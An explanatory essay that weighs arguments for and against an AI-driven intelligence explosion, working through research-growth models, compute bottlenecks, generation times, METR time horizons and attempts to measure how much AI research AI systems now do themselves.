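Thorstad argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but few people would say they have. Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

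Whether growth is linear also depends on the measure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Elo ratings, the usual scores in chess and Go, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The games don't show whether the linear or the exponential description is right for intelligence.

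Ord's point weakens the claim that exponential growth in computing power has brought small returns, at least for games. It doesn't justify Bostrom's inference, which treats growth in computing power as growth in intelligence. It also doesn't meet Thorstad's demand that anyone who says machines have become millions of times more intelligent explain what that means, and why that much more intelligence would make machines that much better at designing AI.

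### Acceleration when every gain is harder than the last

Thorstad's other main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In a blog post on the paper, Thorstad concluded that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow. A commenter on *Summary* replied that this doesn't follow, because the amount of research AI does could grow faster than the difficulty, but added that the paper itself avoids the mistake.

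The reply is easiest to check with a model that economists use for research in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Let $A$ be software efficiency, so that doubling $A$ lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and let $E$ be research effort:

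$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ shows how much faster research goes with more researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ shows how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $E$ is proportional to $A$. With suitable units, the growth rate of $A$ is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

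If $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $A$ starts at 1, each doubling of efficiency requires $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41, times as much research as the one before. But the number of researchers has also doubled, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, which add up to 2. The solution is $A = 1/(1-t/2)^2$, which becomes infinite at time 2 even though every doubling required more research than the last.

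With $\beta = 1.5$, each doubling requires 2.83 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers need 1.41 times as long. Efficiency then grows only quadratically with time, as $A = (1+t/2)^2$.

| Time | $A$ if $\beta = 0.5$ | $A$ if $\beta = 1$ | $A$ if $\beta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
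| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

At time 0.5 the three curves are still so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference between an explosion and a slowdown.

The outcome depends on whether $\lambda/\beta$, often written $r$, is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Thorstad's own example of ideas getting harder to find has a high ratio. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor firms kept Moore's law going although research productivity fell eighteenfold. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed to sustain that pace doubled only about 4 times, which gives a ratio of about 5. But that effort included spending on equipment as well as researchers, so the ratio for research labour alone would be lower.

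### Estimates of the ratio

In 2025, Eth and Davidson made the case for a software-driven explosion, and later work has tried to estimate the ratio for AI software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used published papers as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The three 90% intervals together run from 0.4 to 3.2, and only the language model interval is entirely above 1.

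Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, so the model must fail before then.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the economic theory behind the model, $\lambda$ is normally 1 or below. With $\lambda$ set to 1 and the ratio unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

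Counting papers also leaves out work that spills over from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which modern language models use and which owe much to computer vision. As an alternative, they measured research input by OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. In natural-log terms, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, total input grew by $0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 = 1.15$ a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is then 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, just below the threshold.

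These estimates also depend on the choice of measure. They use training efficiency, but how many AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished models run. If research effort grows as $A^c$, the condition for acceleration becomes $c\lambda > \beta$. With $c = 0.5$ and the averages above, $c\lambda$ is 0.70, below the $\beta$ of 1.01, so progress would slow. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that capability gains raise effective research labour in proportion. They also note that the error could go the other way, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

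### Compute for experiments

The model above sets no limit on the number of experiments. If research needs compute as well as researchers, adding AI researchers on the same chips helps less. Ho and Whitfill correct for this by multiplying the ratio by labour's share of research input, about one third. This lowers their estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to about 0.4 to 0.6. At those values, an explosion driven by software alone would die out.

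This correction assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute to some degree. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate that degree in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up its own improvement without much more hardware. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, leads to the opposite conclusion because labour can hardly replace compute. Both estimates rest on limited data.

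Better software may not remove the compute bottleneck, even though it lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues argue that it also makes training runs more efficient, so in Whitfill and Wu's analysis experiments have to grow along with the larger effective runs. It is unknown whether experiments must grow this way. Scaling laws already let developers predict some results of large runs from small ones, and better predictions would reduce the compute that research needs.

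There are also intermediate cases. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which labour can partly replace compute, and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. One way to get such a limit is to give compute $K$ and labour $L$ equal weight:

$$\text{progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{-0.2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$$

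With both inputs at 1, progress is 1. If the other input stays at 1 while $L$ goes to infinity, the $L$ term vanishes and progress approaches $(1/2)^{-5}$, or 32. This limit rules out a mathematical singularity but would still allow three decades of software progress at today's pace in a single year.

### Delays in the feedback loop

The equations also assume that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, developers first have to train the next model, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of each cycle of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

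The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed would then keep doubling every three months, or grow sixteenfold a year, and never become infinite.

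If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains per generation become. Ord therefore thinks that growth faster than exponential is much more likely than growth to infinity, and expects the faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

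Ord warns that growth over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity unless the form of the curve is already known. If a measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, in many economic models this would be the start of a singularity. But the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity at any date.

### What survives a change of measure

If $A$ and $B$ are two measures of the same machines, and $B$ rises whenever $A$ does, then the machines rank in the same order on both.

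Growth may accelerate on one measure but not the other, because taking logarithms can turn accelerating growth into steady or slowing growth. A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of measure, because any smooth conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. However, the speed-ups reported since 2024 are based on average slopes over a year or more, and changing the measure can alter the ratio between those averages.

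Growth to infinity in finite time carries over from $A$ to $B$ if the conversion has no upper limit and gives a finite value of $B$ for every finite value of $A$. The table shows the explosive case above, with $\beta = 0.5$, on three scales.

| Time | Efficiency $A$ | Doublings, $\log_2 A$ | $A/(1+A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
| 1.75 | 64 | 6 | 98.5% |
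| 1.875 | 256 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 2 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The logarithm grows far more slowly but becomes infinite at the same moment. The percentage can't become infinite because it has a ceiling. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also has a ceiling, so no machine could score infinitely high on it, however fast its software improved.

This partly answers the complaint that intelligence has no agreed scale, because believers in a singularity don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm. But they still have to show that the quantity that explodes drives intelligence up without limit. Ord doubts that efficiency does, because even unlimited computing power might not teach today's systems to excel at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers.

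### The infinite time horizon

METR's time horizon does not meet the other condition, because it can become infinite while ability is still finite. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. If it gets through an hour's worth 90% of the time, its 50% horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. Going from 99.9% to 100% removes one failure per thousand hours' worth of work and makes the horizon infinite.

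An AI that beats people at tasks of any length would therefore have an infinite horizon but finite ability. Ord adds that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of research, an infinite horizon would not by itself shorten the generation time.

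Some forecasts depend on this property. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a case in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If every doubling took 4 months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 12,300 hours, or six years of full-time work, in the same 40 months.

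The assumption of faster-than-exponential growth is reasonable in the long run. If AI eventually matches people on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't establish when that growth will begin, and recent horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether it has begun.

The difference between a constant and a shrinking doubling time matters more if a forecaster thinks AI needs a longer horizon to automate research. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 30 months if the doubling time stays constant and 22 if it shrinks. In either case, an infinite horizon would suggest that AI had caught up with people on METR's kind of task, not that intelligence had exploded.

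### Speed and intelligence

The self-improvement model has a similar limitation, because it describes an explosion in the amount of research labour. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated society and its virtual world both ran on faster and faster computers, outsiders would see its members think and act ever more quickly. The members would notice no change and would be no more intelligent than before.

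Ord makes much the same point about recent economic models, saying they describe an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, based on Chan and colleagues' estimates that it can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a researcher's day of work. This figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI has reached expert level and costs no more to run than today's models.

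Twenty million expert researchers would not be a superintelligence by Chalmers's definition, which does not count speed, but they might well build one. However, a larger number of researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

Progress can be dangerous even if it never becomes infinite. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and leave society much less time to adapt, even though the shape of the curve would stay the same.

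### Measuring AI's share of AI research

If the argument depends on AI doing AI research, researchers could measure that directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add that most benchmarks cover programming and miss other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

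Chan, Winter and colleagues quote internal figures that Anthropic has published. AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. From March to August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% to 26%.

Each additional percentage point of work automated raises the maximum speed-up by more than the one before. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. By the same rule, automating 26% of the work would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times if people still had to do the other 74% at their old pace. The limit would be 50 times at 98% and 100 times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the limit, as does going from 0% to 50%.

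The share is also hard to interpret because AI changes which work gets done, an objection raised in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog. Suppose a team does its usual 100 units of work and AI adds 100 units of side projects worth a tenth as much. AI then does half the work but contributes only 9% of the value. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) writes that code output in particular may mislead because AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and some of it is low-value and would not have been written before.

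Even a perfect measure of how much AI helps researchers would have to be converted into a rate of progress. Kwa guesses that overall research would go twice as fast if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that this doubling would require researchers to be around 5 times as productive, and interprets Anthropic's own statement as implying about 40 times. If progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, these figures correspond to exponents of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.19. The sources don't all define progress in the same way, but their figures differ mostly because they disagree about how much limited compute slows research.

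Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures to be used together, because each has faults that others can offset. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, which companies could calculate from their own accounts. Ho and Whitfill had to guess a version of this share, at 59% to 75%, and the value they used determined whether their estimates fell above or below the threshold for an explosion.
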